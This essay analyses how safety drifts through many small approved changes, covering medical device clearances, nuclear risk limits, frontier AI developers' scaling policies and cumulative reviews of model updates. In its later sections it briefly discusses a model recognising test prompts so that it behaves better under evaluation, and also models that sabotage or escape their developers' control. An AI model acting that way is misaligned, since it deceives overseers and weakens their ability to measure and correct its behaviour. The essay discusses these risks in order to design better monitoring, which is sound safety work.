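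The DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turned in a metal cup, reached American patients in this way. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Its ancestors included early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. DePuy recalled the ASR hips in August 2010, when a British registry showed that surgeons had replaced about one in eight within five years.

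The case shows that a chain of equivalence can connect a new product to one that nobody would still choose, but it is weaker evidence of gradual decline. Surgeons have blamed features of the ASR's own design, such as its shallow cup, so much of the harm may have come from the last step in the chain. A trial comparing the ASR with a good hip of the time, or with a good predicate, could have revealed that harm if it had followed patients for long enough.

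The procedure also differs from a rolling baseline because the manufacturer chooses the predicate and can pick an old one. In 2018 the FDA said that almost a fifth of its clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and it proposed to steer manufacturers towards newer ones. It worried that a new device compared with an old predicate could be cleared without matching later improvements in safety, which is the weakness of a fixed baseline. In 2016 it had already stopped allowing the procedure for metal-on-metal total hips, and required manufacturers to submit evidence that the hips themselves were safe and effective.

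### Counting changes since the last clearance

The FDA uses a different comparison when a manufacturer modifies a device it already sells. The change needs a new clearance if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which the manufacturer initially judges for itself. The agency's guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device* (2017) tells manufacturers to compare the modified device with the most recently cleared version, and to evaluate the cumulative effect of all changes since then.

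Suppose the manufacturer of an infusion pump fits a new battery, then a lighter casing, then a louder alarm that uses more power. Each change may be too minor to need a new clearance. But when the manufacturer assesses the alarm, it has to compare a pump with all three changes against the cleared pump, and it may notice that the alarm drains the new battery too quickly.

This baseline stays fixed between clearances and moves at each one. The new submission again needs a predicate, which can be the manufacturer's own earlier pump. The guidance therefore prevents a long series of unreviewed changes, but the clearance procedure still allows a chain of reviewed ones.

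The FDA has since developed its 2019 idea of agreeing in advance on updates to software that uses AI. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the modifications it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what effects it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission.

The agency's guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software, first issued in final form in December 2024, recommends that the manufacturer compare each modified version of the device with the unmodified version, explain how one modification affects another, and describe the collective effect of making them all. The law also keeps the updates from accumulating across successive predicates by requiring any other manufacturer that uses the device as a predicate to use the version that the FDA cleared, before any change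 made under the plan.

To meet these requirements, a manufacturer must know its future changes well enough to describe them. That is realistic for a program that detects blocked blood vessels and will be retrained on scans from more hospitals. The developer of a general chatbot could not list a year's updates in that detail, and its forecast of their combined effect would be little more than a guess.

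### A limit on the step and on the total

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers both the risk that a change would add and the plant's total risk. Its *Regulatory Guide 1.174*, last revised in 2018, explains how the operator of a nuclear power plant can use risk estimates to support a change to its licence conditions. The main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per year of operation that would severely damage the reactor's fuel. The permitted increase in this frequency depends on how high it already is.

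| Estimated rise per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| More than 10 in a million | It normally does not consider it |
| Between 1 and 10 in a million | It considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 100 in a million |
| Less than 1 in a million | It considers it without requiring a calculation of the total |

If a plant's total is 50 in a million and its operator proposes a series of changes that each add 9 in a million, the first five raise the total to 95. The NRC would not normally consider the sixth, because it would take the total to 104. A rule based only on the size of each change would treat all six alike.

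Very small changes could push the total past 100 in a million without the operator having to calculate it. At 0.9 in a million each, that would take 56 changes. To address this, the guide says that if there are signs a plant's total is considerably above 100 in a million, the operator should look for ways to reduce the risk instead of adding to it. It also says operators should consider each request in light of earlier ones. Ideally the risk model already includes the earlier changes, and operators should track effects it cannot capture, including changes that reinforce each other.

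The regulator does not decide a request on the numbers alone. The change must also preserve several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and the operator must monitor its effects afterwards. These conditions matter because an estimate of core damage frequency leaves out whatever the analysts did not think of, much as the Nimrod's designers missed the path from the fuel tank to the hot duct.

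The method depends on a model of the whole plant that adds up the contributions of pumps, valves, power supplies and human errors to the overall risk. AI developers have no comparable way to add up how much each update contributes to the chance of a catastrophe. They can still copy the structure of the rule, for example by allowing a failure rate to rise by half a percentage point when it is far below the limit and not at all when it is close to it.

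### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which could pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

Measure 1.2 sets up two levels of assessment. Throughout a model's life, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points it defines, such as after a certain time or amount of training, and monitors the model after release. The developer must also complete a full assessment before it first puts the model on the market, and again when Measure 7.6 requires one. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

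In the Model Report, the developer explains to the European Commission's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. More post-training, new tools, more computing power for answering questions and a serious incident can all undermine it. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

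This works as a fixed baseline, because the developer has to judge whether the argument in the last report still holds. Ten updates may each be too small to undermine it, but the developer has to consider the model as it stands after all ten. "Materially" leaves room for judgement, and a developer that considers each update in isolation could apply the rule as if the baseline reset with every update.

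A time limit reduces that danger. A developer must send an updated report on its most capable models on the market, based on a full assessment, at least every six months. It can skip the update for a model if that model has not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

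Appendix 2 defines that last exception, which could have allowed a chain. The developer must not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the risk. The model's scores on relevant benchmarks, where a higher score means more dangerous ability, must not exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin of error. The developer must also not know of any other difference that is likely to increase the risk.

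The reference model must have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its report. If only version one has had a full assessment, the developer has to compare version three with version one. Version three cannot qualify merely because it resembles version two, even if version two resembled version one.

Two gaps remain. The first is that a model on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, even though it may never have had the full assessment, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The second is that similarly safe models do not need evaluation by independent outsiders, and the Code does not make clear whether a model assessed under these reduced requirements has "completed" the full process and can become the next reference.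 If it can, models could form a chain in which each serves as the reference for the next, although the developer would still assess each one itself.

A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if someone discovers a danger that the assessment missed. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or carry out the parts of the assessment that it skipped. Until then, people may keep using models that were approved based on a comparison that is no longer valid.

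### What makes a developer reassess a model

Developers' own policies also have to specify how much a model may change before it needs a new assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) compared a model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. If a preliminary check found that the model was not "notably more capable", no further testing was necessary.

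A model counted as notably more capable if it met either of two conditions. The first was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which expresses an improvement in performance as the increase in training computation that would have produced it. If three successive models each gain a factor of 1.6, none comes near the threshold when compared with its predecessor, but the gains multiply to 4.1, so the third model needs a comprehensive assessment.

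The second condition was that six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured this in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their combined effect. The deadline is a useful backstop because it arrives even if nobody notices a change. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six after finishing one round of evaluations three days late. It argued that the shorter interval led to rushed testing.

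Both conditions were meant to detect growing capability. A model that had become more willing to help with dangerous requests, but no more capable, would not have met the first. The deadline would have led to an assessment, but Anthropic ran its capability tests on models without safety training, so that refusals would not mask what a model was able to do. Other tests would have been needed to detect a slow loss of refusals.

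The policy also contained a fixed baseline. To judge whether a model gave significant help with weapons, Anthropic compared what an attacker could achieve using the model with what the same attacker could achieve using the online resources available in 2023. If it had used the current year's resources instead, each generation of AI models would have raised the baseline for the next, and a model could have seemed to add little only because earlier models already helped so much.

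#### From triggers to regular reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, no longer contains the fourfold threshold or the rule about six months of improvements. Instead, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each type of danger, the report must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards.

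Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. A model without such an analysis does not change the baseline, so small increases in capability still add up. However, the policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly". A short discussion in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, also counts as a public analysis, so the baseline model may have had a much lighter assessment than under the old policy.

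Each Risk Report must discuss noteworthy changes in Anthropic's safeguards since the previous report, and what they imply for the overall risk. In a series of small relaxations, each one might be too minor to be noteworthy. The analysis of absolute risk should still reveal their total effect, if the assessors measure the risk afresh each time and don't rely on their earlier conclusion.

The old and new policies therefore protect against drift in different ways. Version 2.2 could require a comprehensive assessment because of a measured increase, even if nobody was worried. Version 3.4 requires a broad assessment at regular intervals but leaves more of its content to judgement. Regularly reassessing the whole protects against accumulation, and a report every six months is far more frequent than the hazard analyses that American chemical plants do every five years. But assessors can still become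 used to a higher level of risk, as NASA did with foam.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, which it claims makes severe, undetected misalignment unlikely in the new ones. (A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer did not intend.) This experience is relevant, but it resembles the shuttle's record of safe landings, because each model that causes no disaster strengthens the case for the next, even if the danger is growing. The report also argues from the training methods and from tests of the new models, and acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

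OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used looser triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but it covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a frontier model. Later versions need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

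Neither rule specifies whether reviewers should measure the increase from the previous version or from the last fully assessed one. If they use the previous version, a long series of modest updates could escape reassessment until the next major model. The first editions of both frameworks had numerical triggers. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set a goal of evaluating at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning.

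#### When the limit itself is hard to locate

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows why an absolute limit may give less certainty than it seems to. The company wants stronger safeguards in place once AI dramatically speeds up AI development. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined this as two years of progress in one year, measured against the average rate for 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold was growth of 35², or roughly a thousandfold, in one year.

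Version 3.4 keeps the threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress but changes the baseline. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the fastest extended period it has observed without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues. The company recorded these revisions publicly and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

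METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the Risk Report.

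According to Zinner, Anthropic stated on 10 November in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed in current models. An absolute limit cannot drift with each update, but a developer has to know how close its models are to it, and here that depended on a disputed estimate of what progress would have been without AI. Developers can also redefine a limit as they approach it, so an outsider checking for drift has to compare successive versions of the policy as well as successive models.

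### Competitors' models as the baseline

Some policies let a developer judge a model partly by how much risk it adds to the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, and defines it as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

The case for it is strongest when people can easily switch between models. Suppose a competitor's model will help a criminal with an attack 90 per cent of the time, and a second developer's model will help 10 per cent of the time. If the two models' refusals are independent, a criminal who tries both gets help 91 per cent of the time, because 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. By withdrawing its model, the second developer would lower the criminal's chance of getting help by only one percentage point, and it would give up whatever benefits the model had.

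Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The company considers this likely enough to prepare for, though it wrote in July 2026 that it had not yet happened.

The reasoning works much less well for accidents. If a company's model sabotages the company's computers or escapes its control, the harm is no smaller because a rival also has a dangerous model. The two risks add up, because both models can cause damage without anyone choosing between them. A developer that relies on marginal risk should therefore show that its model would only replace another source of the danger in question.

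Even for misuse, many small contributions can make a large total. If ten developers each have a model that helps a criminal 10 per cent of the time, again independently, someone who tries all ten will succeed about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Without any one of them, the chance would still be 61 per cent. Each developer could truthfully say that it adds only about four percentage points, but if all ten continued for that reason, nobody would address the combined 65 per cent risk. The drift argument applies here too, with ten companies in place of ten successive updates.

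The accepted level of danger can also rise over time. If every company may be as dangerous as its most dangerous rival, all of them can move to that rival's level without breaking the rule. If a company may be slightly more dangerous than that, because small differences don't count or are hard to measure, companies can exceed the highest level one after another, raising it each time. This can happen without any developer intending it, and each can show that it stayed close to the industry's standard.

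Critics raised a similar concern when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's commitment not to release potentially unsafe models no longer applied once someone else had released one, which would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's promises. GovAI, which researches AI governance, warned in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that others might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but concluded that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep.

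In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for government action. The 2026 rewrite made competition a central reason for the policy's structure.

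#### Conditions on using the argument

If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, version 3.4 requires its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors and explain how that comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe any benefits of continuing and the steps Anthropic has taken to alert the public and encourage regulation.

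Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve a Risk Report. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees parts of the company's governance. When marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

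This makes it harder for two executives to lower the standard on their own. The protection depends largely on who decides whether the argument played a major role, and under the policy the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret it. The approvals also set no limit on absolute risk, so the board and the trust could accept a slightly higher level each time if competitors had become more dangerous since the last report. They could more easily notice the trend if each report showed the absolute risk in every earlier one.

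Other commitments in Anthropic's policy set a higher standard depending on its position relative to competitors. If the company has strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own models until it can. If it has a clear lead, it will require a strong safety argument and delay development as needed, until it no longer believes the lead is significant. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. The first commitment also requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single careless company would keep it from taking effect.

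OpenAI's framework of April 2025 contains a similar exception, with some limits. The company may adjust its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable protection. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition prevents companies from making their safeguards weaker than a rival's, but a company could still weaken its own whenever a rival did, as long as they stayed slightly more protective.

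The argument from competition also assumes that one company's restraint has little effect on the others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disputes this. He argues that responsible practices spread because job applicants and customers favour companies that adopt them, so a careful developer can lower the risk from the whole industry. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and as Anthropic's chief executive he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. If he is right, a calculation that holds competitors' behaviour constant underestimates how much a developer can lower risk by holding back.

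Anthropic has since delayed some work without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days.

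## Reviewing the accumulated change

A fixed baseline protects against drift only if someone compares the whole system with it from time to time. Operators of many hazardous plants must do this by law every few years, and safety engineers have designed a shorter study specifically for creeping change. AI developers could borrow much of the method, and they can also run an old version again, which refinery operators can't do.

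### Reviews every five years

OSHA requires employers to revalidate a process hazard analysis at least every five years. The consultancy Primatech explains that the team must include someone who knows the method of analysis and someone with experience of the process. The team reviews changes to the process, to facilities that may affect it and to anything off site that an accident could harm. It also checks the analysis against current good engineering practice. OSHA (2019) stated in reply to an enquiry that a long shutdown does not delay the deadline.

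A team could update the analysis by adding each change to the old study. Any mistake in the old study would then remain, and the team might consider the changes one at a time, as the original reviewers did. A team that repeats the analysis from the beginning is more likely to find old mistakes and consider the changes together, but needs more time.

In British waters, the operator of an oil or gas installation must thoroughly review its safety case within five years of the regulator, HSE, first accepting it, and at least every five years after that. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* describes the purpose as giving operators, workers and the regulator confidence that the case is still fundamentally sound. If the operator makes a major modification in the third year, HSE assesses only the parts of the safety case that deal with it, so approving the modification does not restart the five-year period.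 If it did, an installation with a major modification every four years might never have a complete review.

HSE's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019) describes what inspectors should expect from a thorough review of a safety case. The reviewers should examine the safety case's basic assumptions, the ageing of the installation and the standards for new installations. They may use five years of management of change records, the operational risk assessments in force and earlier revisions of the safety case. They should also consider how a modification to one piece of safety equipment affects others, for example whether people can still escape after a change to the access routes. HSE recommends including reviewers who do not maintain the safety case. The operator sends HSE only a summary, which HSE may inspect, but HSE does not formally accept or assess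 the review.

Defects can still build up under this system. HSE's *Integrity Management of FPSOs/FSUs* (2025) lists problems that inspectors found on floating vessels that produce or store oil. Some hulls had corroded beyond the design allowance. Some operators had repeatedly postponed maintenance, and some had not considered that several defects together could cause a progressive collapse of the hull. HSE does not say how many vessels had each problem. It told operators to make their thorough reviews more effective.

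### The creeping change study, step by step

HSE's laboratory developed the creeping change hazard identification study (CCHAZID) for the Energy Institute. *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) describes it as a quick screening study that should complement conventional ones. The Energy Institute found that one day was usually enough for a CCHAZID, whereas updating a HAZOP typically takes several days or weeks.

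The organisers first choose what to study, preferably a whole site or a large section of plant, because a small, simple system may not have changed enough to give the team much to discuss. The team includes engineers from several disciplines, managers who know the plans for the site, and operators and maintenance workers who know the actual condition of the equipment. A chair with some independence from the site leads the discussion, and a scribe records it. Workers may have to criticise their managers' decisions, so the chair sets ground rules and assures everyone of confidentiality.

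The chair then works through keywords on four themes: equipment and infrastructure, the process, the workforce and organisation, and ageing. A creeping change team looks for what is already different, whereas a HAZOP team asks what would happen if, for example, a pipe had too much or too little flow. Prompts make the keywords more specific. In one version, they cover whether leaks are increasing, what proportion of alarms staff ignore, whether the drawings are up to date, and whether changes are concentrated in one system.

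For each problem, the scribe records the possible consequences, the existing safeguards and any action needed. Each action has a person responsible, a deadline and a priority of high, medium or low. In the first two pilot studies, the team also scored some of the problems for frequency and severity and multiplied the scores. The developers then dropped the scoring because it added little.

#### What the pilots found

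The energy company Centrica hosted three pilots. At a gas-fired power station, the team looked at the steam dump, which was ageing and developing problems because the station now used it more often than intended. The second site, an onshore gas terminal, had recently updated its HAZOP. The team found fewer problems there, but some of them came from recent fixes for other problems. At the third site, an offshore gas storage facility, only one offshore worker could attend, and only for the afternoon, but he contributed a great deal that the others did not know.

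Many of the findings were about management. One safety study had stalled because the person doing it had moved to another post. Human factors specialists had not contributed to a new design, staff had trouble keeping diagrams up to date, and one procedure needed rules for overriding automatic shutdowns. A HAZOP team that works from diagrams could easily miss problems like these.

#### The 2025 version

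Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards*, describe how HSE and the energy company E.ON adapted the study for a company with many small sites. They wrote one template for the organisation and another for each site, because a decision about staffing or contractors can affect several sites at once. E.ON chose the pilot site based on the number of modifications and incidents, the hazards and the judgement of experienced staff. The team then rated how likely each change was to contribute to harm to people, finances or the environment, again as high, medium or low.

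In one example, a site had moved a heat detector further from a boiler because the boiler's normal heat kept triggering it. The manufacturer had advised on the new position, based on its experience at other customers' sites. The team rated the danger to people as high because the detector might no longer respond to a fire, and called for an updated fire risk assessment and an independent assessment of the detector in its new position.

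If a change had gone through E.ON's management of change procedure, the team did not discuss it further. It assumed that the original review had dealt with the risks, and E.ON audits the procedure periodically. The drift argument is about approved changes whose total effect nobody has assessed, and this rule would exclude them if applied strictly. The team found one such case anyway, a waste heat boiler that had undergone many changes, all of them approved. These came up because one prompt was about whether there had been a lot of changes, and the team decided that the site should revalidate the boiler's HAZOP with all of them included.

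The team looked back only five years, because people could remember that period reliably and few staff had left. But the three decisions that endangered the Nimrod came about ten years apart, and the Pembroke refinery rerouted its waste stream more than a decade before the explosion. E.ON intends to repeat the study every five years. Two changes made six years apart would then fall into different studies, and a team might never consider them together unless it also consulted older records. E.ON also plans an annual questionnaire for high-risk sites, to show whether a site needs a study sooner.

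### Whether the studies prevent accidents

Neither paper compares accident rates between sites that use the creeping change study and sites that don't. Holroyd and colleagues report clearer priorities, better communication between departments and a more questioning attitude among staff, but these are the impressions of people who designed or used the method. The heat detector case shows that the study can find a real weakness, but not that the site would otherwise have had a serious fire.

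The study's effect on major accidents would be very difficult to measure. Suppose one site in a thousand has a major accident each year, and the study halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 47,000 combined years of operation from sites that use the study and as many from similar sites that don't.

Leaks are a more practical measure because they are more common. If sites average one leak a year and the study prevents a fifth of them, about 350 years of operation in each group would be enough. HSE already keeps a database of offshore hydrocarbon leaks and asks operators to report their equipment numbers as part of each thorough review. Researchers could use these data to compare leak rates before and after reviews, although fewer leaks would not prove that explosions would also become less frequent.

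### A cumulative review for an AI model

Recent proposals for AI safety cases require developers to maintain them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a safety case as an ongoing process, because attackers' methods and models' capabilities change. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also calls for attention to a system's capabilities throughout its life. The proposals differ on what a developer should compare a new version with.

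*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a template for arguing that a system is still acceptably safe after an update. The developer shows that it followed a formal change procedure, that safety tests found no statistically significant decline compared with the previous version or an alternative system, and that safety indicators are within limits it declared in advance. When the comparison is with the previous version, the baseline moves with each update, and a small test could miss a real decline. The declared limits could stop a slow decline, as long as the developer does not loosen them.

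In *ARC-2*, a draft from the company Wybe Labs about robots and other autonomous systems, Eide and Holt (2026) propose using the range of behaviour a system showed when it was certified as a fixed baseline. They would measure how far the system's current behaviour lies outside that range. If the distance exceeds a tolerance, a response agreed in advance follows. They admit that no single number captures this distance, so the operator has to choose several measures to approximate it.

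A cumulative review of a general AI model would need a register of changes, stored earlier versions, rules for when to start the review, and a renewed argument about the whole system.

#### A register of changes

The register would list every change since the last full reassessment, including new training, different reward weights, edits to the system prompt, new tools and changes to the software that runs the model. Each entry would give the change's purpose, its test results and the safety properties it might affect. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a similar package for autonomous systems, combining changes to the model with monitoring logs, incident reports and the parts of the safety argument that need new evidence.

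Counting the entries for each property would serve the same purpose as E.ON's question about concentrations of changes. If developers made five updates in a row to improve a chatbot's personality, the register would list five changes that might affect sycophancy, and reviewers would have a reason to test for it even if each update had seemed harmless.

A register can't list faults that nobody knows about, such as the second fault that Anthropic's workaround had been hiding. Businesses that build products on another company's model have a further difficulty because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the supplier may update the model without telling them.

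#### Old versions on the same tests

Comparing a new model's test scores with an old model's saved scores can mislead, because different people may have rated each model's answers, as in the study by Ford and colleagues. A developer that stores its earlier versions can run old and new versions through the same tests in the same week, with the same raters. It should also store the system prompt, tools and settings that each version used, since these affect its answers too.

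*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of tests that covers the most important tasks and failures that have already occurred. The developer would run it after every change of model or prompt template and every major update to the documents the system uses. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh set each time. It also proposes a measure of how much behaviour changes between consecutive versions:

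D(t, t+1) = the probability that gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x),

where x is a request and gₜ(x) is what version t does with it, such as answer, decline or pass it to a person.

If ten updates each change the outcome for 1 per cent of requests, the latest version may differ from the original on up to 10 per cent of requests, or on none if later updates reversed the earlier changes. The developer cannot work out the total change from the ten separate figures, so they should also calculate D between the original and the latest version. Someone then has to read the affected cases, because D counts improvements and losses alike. D also does not detect a dangerous change in the content of an answer if both versions answer the request.

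#### When to start a review

A developer could start a full review after six months, after twenty updates or when measured losses reach a limit, whichever comes first. The loss limit responds to a decline that the tests can detect. The update limit helps when changes come quickly and affect something nobody measures. The time limit applies even if the model has not changed.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants did not agree on how often to update models of AI risk. Most thought that fixed dates alone were not enough, and that important new evidence should trigger an update, such as a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or proof that an assumption was wrong. This is sensible, but it depends on someone recognising the evidence, so a developer still needs a deadline. HSE's rule about the five-year period would also be useful here, so that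 approving one update does not postpone the next full review.

Eide and Holt treat changes in a robot's surroundings separately. If a warehouse becomes very different from the conditions in which the robot was certified, the robot needs a new certification or a new definition of where it may work, even if its behaviour has not changed. A chatbot might similarly need a new assessment if many people began using it for medical advice.

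#### Renewing the argument

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) proposes saving work by re-examining only the steps of an argument whose conditions an update has changed. The developer can often keep its task definitions and scoring procedures, but needs new evidence about the model's answers if the model has changed materially. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar approach to robots. A minor change may need only targeted tests, while a change to core behaviour or to what the robot is allowed to do physically may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

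These proposals suit single updates, but in a cumulative review they would cause the same problem as E.ON's rule for skipping approved changes. Ten updates could each seem to leave a step of the argument intact but together break it. The periodic review should therefore re-examine every step, including those that no single update appeared to affect.

### Adding up losses that are too small to fail

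An alarm for measured losses has to respond to a series of declines even if none is large enough to block an update. Statisticians developed the cumulative-sum rule in the 1950s to detect small, persistent shifts in factory production. It keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k).

Here x(t) is the loss measured at update t, and a gain counts as a negative loss. The rule subtracts a small allowance k from the loss at every update. The total S starts at zero and never falls below it, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h.

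Suppose each update loses one point, k is 0.5 and h is 1.5.

| Update | Calculation | S | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| 3 | 1.0 + 1 − 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 4 | 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 | 2.0 | Yes |

At the third update, S equals the limit but does not exceed it. Reviewers who accept a one-point loss per update would have passed all four.

S cannot fall below zero, so earlier improvements don't offset later losses. If a model improves by ten points and then loses one point per update, the alarm still comes at the fourth loss, when the model is six points better than the original. A comparison with the original alone would have shown only an improvement.

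The rule in effect compares the latest version with every earlier one. If m is a version's score, S(t) is the largest value of

(mₛ − mₜ) − k(t − s)

over all versions s up to the present one. In words, the rule takes the loss since an earlier version, subtracts k for each update in between, and keeps the worst result. In the table, the worst result at the fourth update comes from the original version: a loss of four points, minus four allowances of 0.5.

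The allowance also lets slow declines go undetected. A model that loses 0.4 points per update never triggers the alarm, because each loss is smaller than k. After 25 updates it has lost ten points and S is still zero. A developer should therefore also compare the model directly with a fixed baseline.

Chance can also trigger an alarm. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2 per cent of prompts, and at each update the developer tests the old and new versions on 500 fresh prompts. The measured difference will typically be off by about 0.9 points, causing roughly one false alarm in 30 updates. If the developer tracks 20 independent properties this way, it can expect at least one false alarm at nearly half of its updates, and staff may begin to ignore the alarms. Raising h to 4 would reduce this to about one in 50 updates across all 20 properties, but a steady loss of one point per update would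 trigger the alarm only at the ninth update. Using more test prompts would reduce false alarms without this delay.

After a real alarm, the developer has to decide whether the present level of risk is acceptable before setting S back to zero and continuing. If the risk is too high, the developer first has to repair the model or restore an earlier version. With the settings in the table, resetting S without this review would let the model lose another four points before the next alarm.

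### When old tests stop working

To compare versions, the developer needs to keep some tests the same, but tests become less useful with age. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks people who publish an evaluation to state in advance what would make them reconsider it. Its examples include saturation, when models do so well that the test no longer distinguishes them, and contamination, when test material gets into a model's training data.

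Saturation is the easiest of these problems to deal with. The developer can write harder prompts and run them on both the stored original and the latest version, so it keeps its baseline when it replaces a test. Attacks designed for one model often fail on another, as Mitra found with Gemma, so the developer should search equally hard for attacks on each version.

Contamination favours the newer version, which may have seen the test during training when the original had not. Keeping some tests private and replacing them regularly reduces this risk. The fresh prompts that *RADE* recommends also help detect contamination. It is a likely explanation if the new version does better than the original on the frozen set but not on fresh prompts of similar difficulty.

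A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose the original model gives unsafe answers 5 per cent of the time, both in tests and in ordinary use. The latest version gives them 6 per cent of the time in ordinary use, but it recognises half of the test prompts as tests and answers all of those safely. Its measured rate is therefore 3 per cent, and the more dangerous model appears safer. Fresh prompts don't solve this if they still look like tests. The developer can test with prompts from real conversations, where privacy rules allow it, and compare the test results with incidents in ordinary use. Neither method can prove that the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

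### When the baseline was wrong from the start

The Nimrod's hot duct and the open vent at Texas City were dangerous in the original designs, so a comparison with those designs would not have revealed the danger. HSE's thorough reviews address this by examining the original assumptions and comparing old installations with the standards for new ones. For AI, participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop suggested recording each assumption in a risk model, along with the evidence for it and how confident people are in it. For example, a safety case might assume that few attackers have the skill to get past a model's refusals. If someone then published a program that bypassed the refusals automatically, the developer would have to reassess even the original version of the model.

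Sometimes the developer has to replace the baseline. Eide and Holt would let a newly certified system start with a clean record, but it would have to pass a test based on each confirmed failure that led to the new certification. They would also set aside a single very bad result until a repeat test or other evidence confirms it. If every bad result counted permanently, occasional measurement errors would eventually leave a robot not permitted to do anything.

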